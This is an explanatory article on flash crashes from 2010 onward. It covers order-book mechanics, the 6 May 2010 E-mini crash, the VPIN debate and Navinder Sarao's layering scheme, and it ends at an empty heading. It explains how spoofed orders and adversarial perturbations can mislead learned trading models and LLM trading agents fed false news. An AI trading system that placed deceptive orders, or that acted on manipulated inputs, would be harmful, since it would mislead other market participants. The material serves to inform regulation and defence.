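# Flash crashes and the vulnerability of trading algorithms to manipulated orders, from 2010 to 2026

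## Order books, trading programs and the ways they can be misled

A flash crash is a large fall in the price of a share, a future or a currency, followed by a recovery, both within minutes or hours. The best known hit US markets on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost about 9%, most of it within minutes, and then regained much of the loss. Computer programs now do much of the trading on exchanges, and in a flash crash they sell, or stop buying, in response to one another's orders faster than people can step in. Some traders have also found they can mislead these programs by placing orders they never intend to fill. Regulators and researchers therefore need to work out how a burst of unusual orders grows into a crash, and whether programs that learn from data are easier or harder to mislead than programs that follow hand-written rules.

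### A small order book

Exchanges accept two main types of order. A limit order has a price limit, such as "buy 200 shares at $99.99 or less". If nobody will sell at that price, the order waits in the order book, the exchange's list of waiting orders sorted by price. A market order has no price limit and trades at once against the best-priced waiting orders on the other side, moving to the next price when the shares at one price run out.

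Suppose the book for an invented share looks like this:

| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $100.03 | | 500 |
| $100.02 | | 300 |
| $100.01 | | 200 |
| $99.99 | 200 | |
| $99.98 | 300 | |
| $99.97 | 500 | |

Depth is the quantity waiting to trade near the current price, here 1,000 shares on each side. Suppose someone sends a market order to sell 500 shares. The first 200 sell at $99.99 and the other 300 at $99.98, an average of $99.984. The best price available to the next seller is now $99.97, two cents lower than before. This drop is the order's price impact. If ten times as many shares had been waiting at each price, the whole order would have sold at $99.99 and the best price would not have changed.

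Many trading programs reduce the book to a single number, the order imbalance:

imbalance = (buy size − sell size) / (buy size + sell size)

The imbalance runs from −1, when only sellers are waiting, to +1, when only buyers are. In the table it is (1,000 − 1,000) / 2,000, which is zero. Now a trader adds an order to sell 4,000 shares at $100.03. The sell side grows to 5,000 shares and the imbalance drops to (1,000 − 5,000) / 6,000, or about −0.67. No shares have traded and the best prices have not changed, but a program that treats a heavy sell side as a sign that prices will fall will now lower its own prices or sell. Suppose the buy orders at $99.98 include a genuine order for 100 shares from the same trader. Once the programs' selling has filled that order, the trader cancels the order to sell 4,000 shares, having bought 100 shares cheaply.

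Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, so that others misread supply or demand. The Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, prohibits it. Intent distinguishes spoofing from honest trading, because honest traders also cancel orders often, and their orders look the same as false ones in the order data. For example, a market maker, which continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the gap between the two prices, has to replace those offers whenever its estimate of the value changes.

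The spoofer risks having a large buyer take all 4,000 shares. Placing the order two cents behind the best offer makes that less likely, but it also misleads fewer programs. A program that computes the imbalance only from the shares at the best buy and sell prices still counts 200 on each side. To mislead that program, the spoofer has to move the order to $100.01, where it is more likely to be filled because only 200 shares are ahead of it in the queue.

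### How a fall feeds on itself

A little algebra shows how a modest sale can turn into a large fall in price. Let λ (lambda) be the amount by which selling one share lowers the price, so that selling S shares lowers it by λS. In the book above, 500 shares moved the best price by two cents, so λ is $0.00004 per share. Let β (beta) be the number of shares that other traders sell for each dollar the price falls. They may sell because they have standing instructions to do so below a certain price, because their programs follow trends, or because their firms have to cut risk when they lose money.

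The first sale lowers the price by λS. Other traders respond by selling β × λS shares, and that lowers the price by a further λβ × λS. The second fall brings out more selling, and so on, with every round λβ times the size of the one before:

total fall = λS × (1 + λβ + (λβ)² + …) = λS / (1 − λβ), while λβ is below 1

If the other traders sell 12,500 shares for each dollar the price falls, λβ is 0.5. The 500-share sale lowers the price by two cents, the response to it by another cent, the response to that by half a cent, and so on, for a total of four cents, double the original impact. If they sell 22,500 shares per dollar, λβ is 0.9 and the rounds shrink more slowly, from 2 cents to 1.8 to 1.62 and so on, for a total of 20 cents. An 80% increase in the other traders' response makes the total fall five times as large.

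At λβ = 1 every round is as big as the last, so the sum has no limit, and above 1 each round is bigger than the last. A real price would still stop falling at some point, for reasons the formula leaves out: bargain hunters start buying, sellers run out of things to sell, or the exchange halts trading.

λ depends on the depth of the order book. If q shares are waiting at every one-cent step, a sale of S shares uses up S/q steps, so λ is $0.01/q. (The 500-share sale above met 250 shares per step on average.) Halving the depth doubles λ, which raises λβ from 0.5 to 1 even if sellers are no more nervous than before. Market makers can protect themselves from a fast fall by cancelling their buy orders, so depth may vanish just when the selling arrives.

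This is an illustration, not a forecast. It holds λ and β constant, though both can change from second to second, and it assumes that impact grows in proportion to size. It does show that a spoofer can set off a fall without selling anything. If the false order of 4,000 shares leads some programs to sell 500, those 500 are the S in the formula.

β describes the market as a whole. It adds up all traders' responses, so those who buy when the price falls reduce it. Programs that read the same data are more likely to sell together than programs that read different data, whose trades may partly cancel out. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), warns that shared inputs and targets may produce correlated behaviour and feedback loops.

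### Four kinds of trader

"Algorithmic trading" covers programs that have little in common. Some make no trading decisions. An execution algorithm, for example, splits a large order that someone else has decided on into small ones and sends them over time. Programs that make trading decisions differ in the data they use and in how their responses to it were developed.

A fixed-rule trading program follows the rules its programmer wrote and does not learn from experience. The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report on a 2022 investigation, gives the simple example of a program that sends a buy order if the price has risen by more than 1% over the past ten seconds, on the assumption that it will keep rising. Such a program uses a few inputs chosen by experienced traders, and anyone with the code can work out what it will do.

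A fitted price predictor changes how the program forecasts prices but keeps the instruction "if up, buy". In the AFM's companion example, a logistic regression, a formula that weighs its inputs and returns the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, takes in 1,000 quantities and outputs "up" or "down". A fitting procedure adjusts the weights so that forecasts made from past data deviate as little as possible from the prices that followed. The firms that the AFM studied used models ranging from such regressions to neural networks, with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Most of these inputs described the order book and recent prices, and many were variants of one another, such as the imbalance over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. The firms also updated the weights regularly, so the same order book can lead to different orders a few weeks later.

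With reinforcement learning the forecast can drop out altogether. The program tries actions, often in a simulated market, receives a numerical reward such as profit, and comes to choose more often the actions that paid. What it ends up with is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the market. The AFM describes a market maker's program that can place its buy order at any of 100 price levels and has learned that, in a book like the present one, the fifth-best level contributed most to past profits. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, write the usual objective as a sum. Training looks for the policy π that makes the expected value of

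R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

as large as possible, where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. For trading, the reward is typically the return divided by the volatility, which leads the program to hold less when prices swing wildly. People still choose the reward and the menu of actions. They do not know beforehand which action the program will pick, and this is the real break with the price predictor, whose actions a programmer wrote down.

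Language-model agents read text as well as market data, so false news stories can mislead them, as false orders can. Aldridge and colleagues describe FinMem, a 2023 design by Yu and colleagues, in which a profile sets the agent's risk tolerance and trading style. Its memory has layers, with daily news in the shallowest, quarterly reports in a deeper one and annual reports in the deepest. A decision module retrieves what seems relevant and combines it with the current state of the market. The agent's response to a headline comes largely from the language model's general training on text, together with the instructions and memories the designers give it. The designers may not have written or fitted a rule for that kind of headline, so the response is hard to predict.

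### Tampering with what a program reads

In computer science, an adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input that someone computes to make the output wrong. If the model f gives the right answer f(x) for the input x, the attacker looks for a change d, no larger than some set limit, for which f(x + d) is wrong. Much of the research concerns images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can alter a classifier's answer. A spoofer may rely on a feel for how other traders react, whereas an attacker computes an adversarial perturbation using the model itself or a copy. Researchers have since used this method to compute false orders.

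Markets make it unusually convenient to alter a program's input. To do this to a medical or military system, an attacker must first gain access to a scanner or sensor, but anyone with a trading account can change an exchange's published order book by sending an order. The 4,000 shares in the example directly changed the imbalance calculated by every program that counts all three price levels. However, attackers can add and withdraw only their own orders, cannot change past trades, and always risk an unwanted fill.

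The AFM thinks learned models might be more exposed to spoofing than hand-written rules, for three reasons. A learned model has more inputs, and a firm can add one because it improves the forecast without understanding why. Rivals who fit models to similar data can work out which inputs matter and manipulate those. And since the order-book imbalance may enter the model in ten combinations with other inputs, its effect on the model's orders is hard to trace, so spoofing could go unnoticed for longer.

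These arguments are based on how the models are built. The AFM studied the programs' inner workings and deliberately left out how they interact with other programs in the market. One can also argue the opposite. A predictor fitted to data full of false orders may learn to give little weight to large orders far from the current price, whereas a hand-written rule will be misled by them until somebody rewrites it. Experiments are needed to decide between the two arguments.

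Defences specific to AI are uncommon. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) reports that only 73 of 323 Dutch financial firms surveyed had security measures aimed at AI-specific weaknesses such as poisoned training data or adversarial attacks. The low number is partly explained by the fact that nearly half of the 323 firms neither used AI nor planned to within a year.

### How much trading relies on learned models

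Press figures often fail to separate algorithmic trading from trading that uses machine learning. About 75% of transactions on Dutch venues are algorithmic, according to an AFM paper summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes market watch on algorithmic trading* (2023), but that count includes programs that learn nothing. In 2022 the AFM examined four major proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money) and found a machine-learned component in 80% to 100% of their equity and futures algorithms. The component was almost always a price predictor, and none of the algorithms used reinforcement learning. With only four firms, the range is weak evidence about others. The AFM's newer survey, from the first half of 2025, covers more firms but is less specific. It found that 26 of 36 proprietary traders used AI or planned to within twelve months, and of those 26, 65% used it to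 tune trading algorithms and 62% to predict prices. Thirteen firms reported reinforcement learning, but that count combines all types of firm, and it is not evidence that any of them trades with it. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026 in which 86% of 196 firms used AI somewhere in the business, as Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports. Some 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to take on high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even counting planned uses. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe only the participants. Machine-learned predictors were therefore routine at a few of the fastest firms by 2022, while agents that trade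 on their own authority still appeared rare in late 2026.

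## The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the 6 May 2010 crash centres on an execution algorithm that set its sales at a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume in the previous minute. The algorithm did not learn or forecast anything. The account comes from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Later researchers have mostly kept the report's timeline, but they disagree about how much the algorithm mattered and whether the fast traders on the other side of its orders made the fall worse.

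### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled markets since the morning of 6 May, and by 2:30 p.m. New York time (used throughout this section) the Dow was down about 2.5%. The crash started in the E-mini S&P 500 future, which trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, owned by CME Group. The contract's value follows the S&P 500 share index at $50 per index point, so one contract was worth a little over $50,000. CFTC and SEC staff found that buy-side depth in its order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion. In the simple model of price impact above, that loss of depth by itself roughly doubles λ, the fall in price per contract sold.

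At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge that would gain value if the shares it owned lost value. The staff did not name the company, but the press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed. The staff found only two single-day sales of that size or larger in the E-mini in the previous twelve months, one of them by the same company, so Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* slightly understates how unusual the order was when it calls it "large but basically unremarkable". For its earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold 75,000 in about twenty minutes, because it had set its algorithm to aim for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

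At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, longer-term investors, and arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell the equivalent in another when the two prices drift apart. By the staff's count, the high-frequency traders held a net 3,300 contracts or so when they began to reduce their position. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts net, while trading nearly 140,000 in total, and the E-mini fell by about 3%.

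The worst fifteen seconds were from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, when the price dropped another 1.7%. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in that time, about half of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The staff compared this to a game of hot potato, because firms bought contracts and almost immediately sold them to other firms that did the same. Volume soared although hardly anyone wanted to keep what they had bought. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

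At that moment the exchange's Stop Logic system paused trading. The system guards against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. It pauses trading when such a chain would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about 0.6%. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing traded. An auction then set the first new price, and trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and soon began to climb, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

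The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the pause. It kept selling afterwards and finished at about 2:51, while the market was rising.

### Why the seller sped up

Selling a fixed share of volume is a sensible way to avoid attention when volume reflects demand. It usually does, so a seller who accounts for 9% of heavy volume should not move the price much. But volume was a poor measure of demand during the fifteen seconds of hot-potato trading. Nine percent of the high-frequency traders' 27,000 contracts is 2,430, about twelve times what those traders were prepared to keep.

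The seller's own contracts also add to the volume that sets its pace. Suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and that buyers pass on each contract the algorithm sells m more times within the minute. If the algorithm sells s contracts this minute, then next minute it sells

0.09 × (10,000 + (1 + m) × s)

The algorithm starts with 900 contracts, 9% of the others' 10,000. What happens next depends on m:

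| Times buyers pass each contract on (m) | Pace the algorithm moves towards, contracts per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 1,957 | about 40 minutes |
| 9 | 9,000 | about 16 minutes |

Each extra contract sold leads to 0.09 × (1 + m) further sales a minute later. This number corresponds to λβ in the formula for a falling price. It is 0.54 when m is 5 and 0.9 when m is 9. It reaches 1 when m is slightly above 10, and the algorithm's sales then grow every minute until the order is complete.

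These inputs are invented, and the calculation leaves out everyone else who traded more because the market was falling. But the real algorithm did speed up, selling roughly 2,600 contracts a minute before the pause and about 7,000 a minute after it. The price was rising during the faster selling, so the speed of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself. The price rose despite the faster selling because buyers, who had largely left the order book before the pause, came back during and after it.

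### Shares at one cent and at $100,000

Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market. When E-mini futures became cheap relative to the shares in the index, they bought the futures and sold either those shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the whole index and trades like a single share. SPY fell along with the E-mini.

The second stage of the crash started at about 2:45, as the E-mini was reaching its low. Many firms' trading systems now stopped, as they were programmed to do when prices moved too far too fast. People at the firms then had to judge whether the prices on their screens were real, how much risk they already held, and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. CFTC and SEC staff learned from interviews that some market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, others offered to trade less, and a significant number withdrew altogether.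 Dealers who normally filled small investors' orders from their own holdings sent many of them to the exchanges instead, including stop orders triggered by the fall, as buyers were withdrawing.

Some orders executed against placeholder quotes, called stub quotes. Market makers required to quote buying and selling prices at all times could use prices at which they never expected to trade, such as one cent to buy and $99,999.99 to sell. Once the genuine buy orders in a share were gone, a market order to sell might execute at one cent.

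Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, according to Nautilus. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble fell from around $60 to $39. Apple fell by a fifth, though some of its shares traded at close to $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. But more than 98% of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

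That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, gave an early count of 286 affected securities, and many of the cancelled trades were in exchange-traded funds. Many people were left with bad prices that fell short of the cut-off. Somebody who sold Procter & Gamble at $39, about 35% below the earlier price, had to accept the sale, while the seller of Accenture at one cent got the shares back. Traders could not have known during the crash which trades the exchanges would cancel, which gave them one more reason to stay out of the market.

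### What the high-frequency traders did

The best evidence on the fast traders comes from *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). The four economists had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. They had records of every E-mini trade in the main session from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. The official report drew on an early version of their work, so the two are not independent.

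More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. No E-mini trader has a formal duty to quote prices, so there was no official list of market makers, and the economists sorted the accounts by behaviour instead. They first identified the intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold all day and held little. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position could average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its minute-by-minute position could typically differ from that closing level by no more than 0.5% of volume.

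| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 intermediaries with the most trades |
| Market Makers | All other intermediaries, on average 189 active each day before the crash |
| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Accounts trading ten contracts or more whose net purchases or sales for the day equal at least 15% of their volume |
| Small Traders | Accounts trading fewer than ten contracts that day |
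| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else, arbitrageurs included |

The first two labels depend only on trading from 3 to 5 May, so an account that behaved like an intermediary on those days kept its label on 6 May whatever it did in the crash. If the labels had also depended on 6 May, a firm that panicked might have dropped out of its category, which would have made the category look calmer than it was.

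The first finding is that High Frequency Traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and Market Makers never more than 1,500, while the fund company wanted to sell 75,000. These intermediaries bought as the price fell, until they had as many contracts as they were willing to hold. In the minutes before the low, Fundamental Sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference, and could take on more than the intermediaries because they were probably selling shares to offset their purchases.

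Shortly before the pause, High Frequency Traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had collected into other traders' buy orders, as the price fell sharply. Market Makers held theirs until after the pause. High Frequency Traders kept trading throughout. Their share of volume fell from 34% on the earlier days to 29%, but total volume had more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts than usual.

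To test whether their behaviour had changed, Kirilenko and colleagues related each group's buying in a given second to price changes in that second and the twenty before it:

Δyₜ = α + φΔyₜ₋₁ + δyₜ₋₁ + b₀Δpₜ + b₁Δpₜ₋₁ + … + b₂₀Δpₜ₋₂₀ + εₜ

Here y is the group's holding, Δy is the change in it over one second, and Δp is the change in price. The b coefficients show how the group's buying varies with price changes, the φ and δ terms control for its recent trading and holdings, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

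For Market Makers, b₀ was negative, meaning that they bought in seconds when the price fell, as expected of traders who profit by taking the other side of others' trades. For High Frequency Traders, b₀ and the next few coefficients were positive, meaning that they bought as the price rose and sold as it fell. The coefficients had turned negative by the tenth second. On the three normal days, the price also tended to rise in the second after High Frequency Traders bought and to stay higher for the next twenty seconds. This fits the idea that the fastest firms spot a coming price change and trade against slower firms' offers before those firms can update them.

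When prices fell on 6 May, the trading pattern of Market Makers changed but that of High Frequency Traders did not. This result does not by itself clear the high-frequency firms, and Kirilenko and colleagues described the firms' role differently in successive versions of their paper. The 2011 draft concluded that the firms had not set off the crash but had made it worse by their response to the selling. The 2014 draft concluded that they had not caused it but had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The abstract of the published article reports only that the firms' trading pattern stayed the same.

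Both statements can be true, because a firm can react to a falling price exactly as it did the day before and still push the price down further if there are far fewer buy orders. In the feedback formula, β stays the same while λ rises. The 2,000 contracts were few next to the algorithm's 35,000, but they were nearly twice as many as all the buy orders left in the book at 2:45:28. The regression cannot show how much of the fall they caused, and the economists draw no causal conclusion from it because prices and holdings affect each other.

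Their data also cover only trades, so they exclude orders that a trader placed and then cancelled, such as the false orders that US prosecutors later attributed to the British trader Navinder Sarao.

### Doubts about the single seller

CME Group told Congress in May 2010 that its markets had functioned properly, and counted 5.7 million E-mini contracts traded on the day of the crash. The fund company's order was only 1.3% of that total. When the official report appeared, CME Group objected that the company had done more than half of its selling while the price was rising. The staff's figures are consistent with this.

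The algorithm's sales should, however, be compared with the gap between investors' selling and buying, rather than with the whole day's volume. In the thirteen minutes before the pause, the traders the staff classified as fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, including the algorithm's 35,000, while fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Without the algorithm's sales, and with everything else unchanged, investors' selling and buying would have roughly cancelled out. Some of those buyers came in only at the lower price, so other trading would have changed too, but an order that large relative to the gap is hard to dismiss.

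Another of the exchange's arguments, like the algorithm, treated volume as a sign of liquidity. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), a note from four days after the crash, used volume as one measure to compare the E-mini's liquidity with that of SPY. Between 2:30 and 3:00 the dollar value traded in the E-mini was 300% to 400% greater than in SPY, and from about 2:45 to 2:50 it was nearly eight times as large. But part of the volume at the height of the crash came from intermediaries passing contracts to one another, and at the start of those five minutes the buy side of the E-mini's order book was almost empty.

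Nanex, a market data company that published long analyses of the crash, disputed a different part of the official account. It argued that the fund company's algorithm never sent an order that would trade at once, but only placed offers to sell and waited for buyers. If so, somebody else's selling used up the buy orders and pushed the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who studied the seller's trades, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade at once. Kirilenko and colleagues cite that finding against Nanex. Nanex could still be right that the algorithm waited for buyers for much of its order, but waiting orders can also depress a price, since any program that reads the order book will count them as supply.

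In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen propose that the price collapsed because arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally, a large seller of E-mini contracts also reaches buyers of SPY and the underlying shares, because arbitrageurs buy the future and sell the other two. Suppose there are q contracts' worth of buy orders at each price step in the E-mini, and the same amount in the stock market. While arbitrageurs connect the two markets, a sale of S contracts lowers the price by S/(2q) steps. If they stop, the same sale lowers it by S/q steps, twice as far, and the seller gets much worse prices even though nobody has cancelled an order in the E-mini.

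In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers explain that prices for the same shares stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because a common cause could produce the same sequence. If market makers in a share get worried and pull out, its prices will drift apart between venues and then fall, even without arbitrage.

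This account also has to fit with the official one, in which arbitrageurs traded enough to pull the stock market down. Kirilenko and colleagues likewise found that the most active Opportunistic Traders bought large numbers of futures during the crash, probably as one half of an arbitrage, but their records covered only the E-mini and could not show the other half. Both accounts can be true if arbitrageurs bought futures and sold stocks for some minutes, then stopped when they no longer trusted the prices or could not trade on them fast enough. The seller would then have lost these buyers at about the time the high-frequency traders reached their own limits.

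### VPIN, a proposed warning signal

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, looked for signs of trouble in the hours before the big sale. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who are better informed. Economists call such order flow toxic, and market makers cut back or leave when there is too much of it. Lopsided trading can be a sign of toxic flow, so the three authors devised a measure of it called VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading.

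VPIN divides trading into equal amounts of volume instead of equal lengths of time. Each "bucket" contains V contracts, one-fiftieth of an average day's volume, and the measure covers the last n buckets, usually 50:

VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + |B₂ − S₂| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|) / (n × V)

B is the number of contracts in a bucket for which the buyer started the trade, and S is the number for which the seller did. If three buckets of 1,000 contracts each have B values of 600, 800 and 500, the differences between B and S are 200, 600 and 0, so VPIN is 800/3,000, or about 0.27. VPIN would be 1 if, in each bucket, buyers started all the trades or sellers did.

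VPIN's developers calculated that it was already higher than 90% of its past values shortly before noon on 6 May. By 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the fund company started to sell, it had reached the highest level in their E-mini data. If they are right, the market was fragile long before the sale, and an exchange monitoring VPIN could have acted.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, studied the same market and concluded that VPIN reached its record high after the crash. They also found that VPIN predicted short-term volatility poorly, and they attributed most of its limited success to its mechanical tendency to rise with the pace of trading.

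The problem is that VPIN estimates B and S from price changes, not from a record of who started each trade. It divides the day into minutes, and the 2011 version counted a whole minute's volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. On an average day, a bucket covers about eight minutes of the main session, and the rising and falling minutes partly cancel out. When trading is frantic, a single minute can fill several buckets. Each of those buckets then counts as all buying or all selling, so VPIN jumps even if buyers and sellers are evenly matched.

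A 2012 version splits each interval's volume according to the size of the price change. If the price falls by one standard deviation, for example, it counts 16% of the volume as buying and 84% as selling. This is less crude, but it builds price swings into a number that is supposed to warn of them. In a later paper, Andersen and Bondarenko used the exchange's quote records to work out whether the buyer or the seller had started each trade. VPIN calculated from this more accurate split moved in the opposite direction to the published version.

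Easley and his co-authors replied that their critics had not followed the published method, which may explain some of the disagreement over when VPIN reached its record. Their reply does not address the objection that VPIN rises whenever trading is hectic, and trading on 6 May was hectic well before 2:32. Someone watching volume and volatility that afternoon could have got much the same warning without calculating VPIN.

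### Simulations of the day

Nobody can rerun 6 May without the fund company, so researchers have turned to agent-based models, which are simulated markets where many small programs send orders to an artificial order book. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Based Model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, built one with the kinds of trader that Kirilenko and colleagues had identified. Each kind sends orders at its own speed and typical distance from the current price, in proportions that match the real market. The agents have "zero intelligence", meaning that they draw their orders at random from set ranges and do not try to make a profit.

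Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2022), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, adjusted their simulated traders until simulated prices showed the statistical patterns of real E-mini prices at millisecond resolution. They then added a large seller that followed a volume-share rule like the one in the official report, and the resulting crash resembled the historical one. They ran the model many times to measure how the size of the crash depended on the seller's percentage of volume, the limit on market makers' holdings, and how often fundamental traders came to the market.

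The real seller set a single target of 9% of trading volume, but a simulation can test 3% or 20% with everything else the same, which no record of the day can do. The simulation also shows that the mechanism in the official report is enough to produce a crash, at least in a market built along those lines, but not that it caused the real one. The modellers chose the traders' rules and included the seller already blamed in the official report, and different rules might produce an equally convincing chart. Simulated market makers also follow their instructions, whereas people at the real firms had to decide whether to trust the data on their screens. Gao and colleagues simulated a single security on a single exchange, so the break between markets that Menkveld and Yueshen describe could not occur in their model, whether or not it occurred in 2010.

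## Navinder Sarao's false orders and the dispute over their effect

In April 2015, London police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader from Hounslow. The CFTC and the US Justice Department accused him of pushing down the price of E-mini futures with false sell orders on many days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Some of the best evidence for doubting that his orders had much to do with the crash came from the CFTC's own expert.

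### How the program worked

Sarao traded with off-the-shelf software, and in June 2009 he asked for extra features. According to emails in the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), he wanted to place several orders at different prices with one click, and to have an order canceled automatically if the market price came close to the order's price.

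When Sarao switched the finished program on, it placed four to six large sell orders, each one tick (the smallest price step, worth $12.50 per contract) from the next. The lowest was usually three or four ticks above the best offer. The program moved the orders with the market, typically within half a second, which kept up the pressure when the price fell and kept the orders out of buyers' reach when it rose. On twelve days that the CFTC examined closely, his orders averaged 504 contracts, against seven for other traders. While the program ran, he typically sold contracts and bought them back at a slightly lower price. After switching it off, he usually bought contracts and sold them as the price recovered.

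Sarao also had ways to keep false orders from trading when he placed them closer to the market. The exchange fills orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, and moves an order to the back of the queue if its size increases. A second program therefore added one contract to his order whenever other traders queued behind it. He also placed orders by hand for 2,000 contracts, the exchange's maximum, at the best price and left them there for only a second or two while he filled a smaller, genuine order on the other side of the market.

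FBI agent Gregory LaBerta's *Criminal Complaint* (2015) includes a letter from the exchange to Sarao, dated 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, about orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened. The exchange reminded him that it expected such orders to be genuine. Sarao told his broker that he had phoned the exchange and "told em to kiss my ass".

### The orders of 6 May

Sarao ran the layering program for about four hours and 25 minutes that day. The longest run began at 12:17 p.m. New York time with orders for 3,000 contracts, which he raised to 3,600 at about 2:13. Those orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the visible book, which shows the ten best prices on each side. Between 1:33 and 2:45 he also manually placed 135 sell orders of 188 or 289 contracts each, and cancelled 132 before they traded. LaBerta reported that none of the layered orders traded, but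 according to the later civil settlement, 81 contracts did.

He switched the program off at 2:40:12, about eight minutes after the fund company's algorithm started selling. The E-mini's 3% slide began about a minute after the shutdown, and the exchange paused trading five minutes after it.

At the switch-off, his 3,600 contracts nearly equalled all the visible buy orders, but the sell side was already heavy without them. If his orders were 29% of the sell side, other traders were offering about 8,800 contracts against roughly 3,600 on the buy side. The imbalance, on the −1 to +1 scale used above, was then about −0.55 with his orders and −0.42 without them. If his share was 20%, the figures were −0.67 and −0.60. A program that sold whenever sell orders far outnumbered buy orders would probably have sold with or without his orders.

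### What he admitted

To convict someone under the Dodd–Frank spoofing ban, prosecutors must prove that the trader knowingly placed an order and intended, at that moment, to cancel it before it traded. The U.S. Department of Justice (2018) described the offence this way in a later case against other traders. A change of mind after placing the order is not enough. Prosecutors do not have to show that the order moved the price or caused a crash. Sarao's emails were valuable evidence because they showed what he wanted the orders to do. He had told one programmer that he wanted to "spoof" the market down when he was short (and so would gain from a fall).

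The spoofing ban took effect on 16 July 2011, so Sarao's orders on 6 May 2010 could not have broken it. The spoofing count in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) concerns five sell orders of 300 contracts each on 10 March 2014. The crash day falls under the other count, wire fraud, which covers a scheme from 2009 to 2014. Sarao admitted that on 6 May he switched the layering program on about 14 times and that its orders averaged over 20% of the sell side while it ran. He did not admit in the criminal case to causing the crash.

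He conceded more in the civil case. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), he admitted everything in the CFTC's complaint, including that he had created artificial prices on 6 May and contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. The CFTC had alleged that this imbalance contributed to the conditions behind a 3.61% fall in the E-mini, but it measured that fall from 12:17 to 2:40, which excludes the steepest part of the crash.

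In *Release Number 7156-15* (2015), the CFTC said that Sarao's conduct had contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash, without calling him its cause. LaBerta went a little further, writing in a heading that the manipulation had contributed to the crash itself. Sarao settled, so neither claim was tested at a trial with opposing experts. The settlement also bars him from publicly denying the court's findings, so his silence since then is little evidence either way.

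His punishment also did not depend on whether his orders helped cause the crash. The plea agreement set out a provisional guideline range of 78 to 97 months in prison, based partly on his unlawful gain of about $12.9 million but not on losses in the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that prosecutors asked the judge to spare him more time in jail because he had helped them catch other market cheats. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and the judge added a year of home detention. In the civil case, the court ordered him to hand over the $12.9 million and pay a penalty of twice that amount.

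### How far false orders move prices

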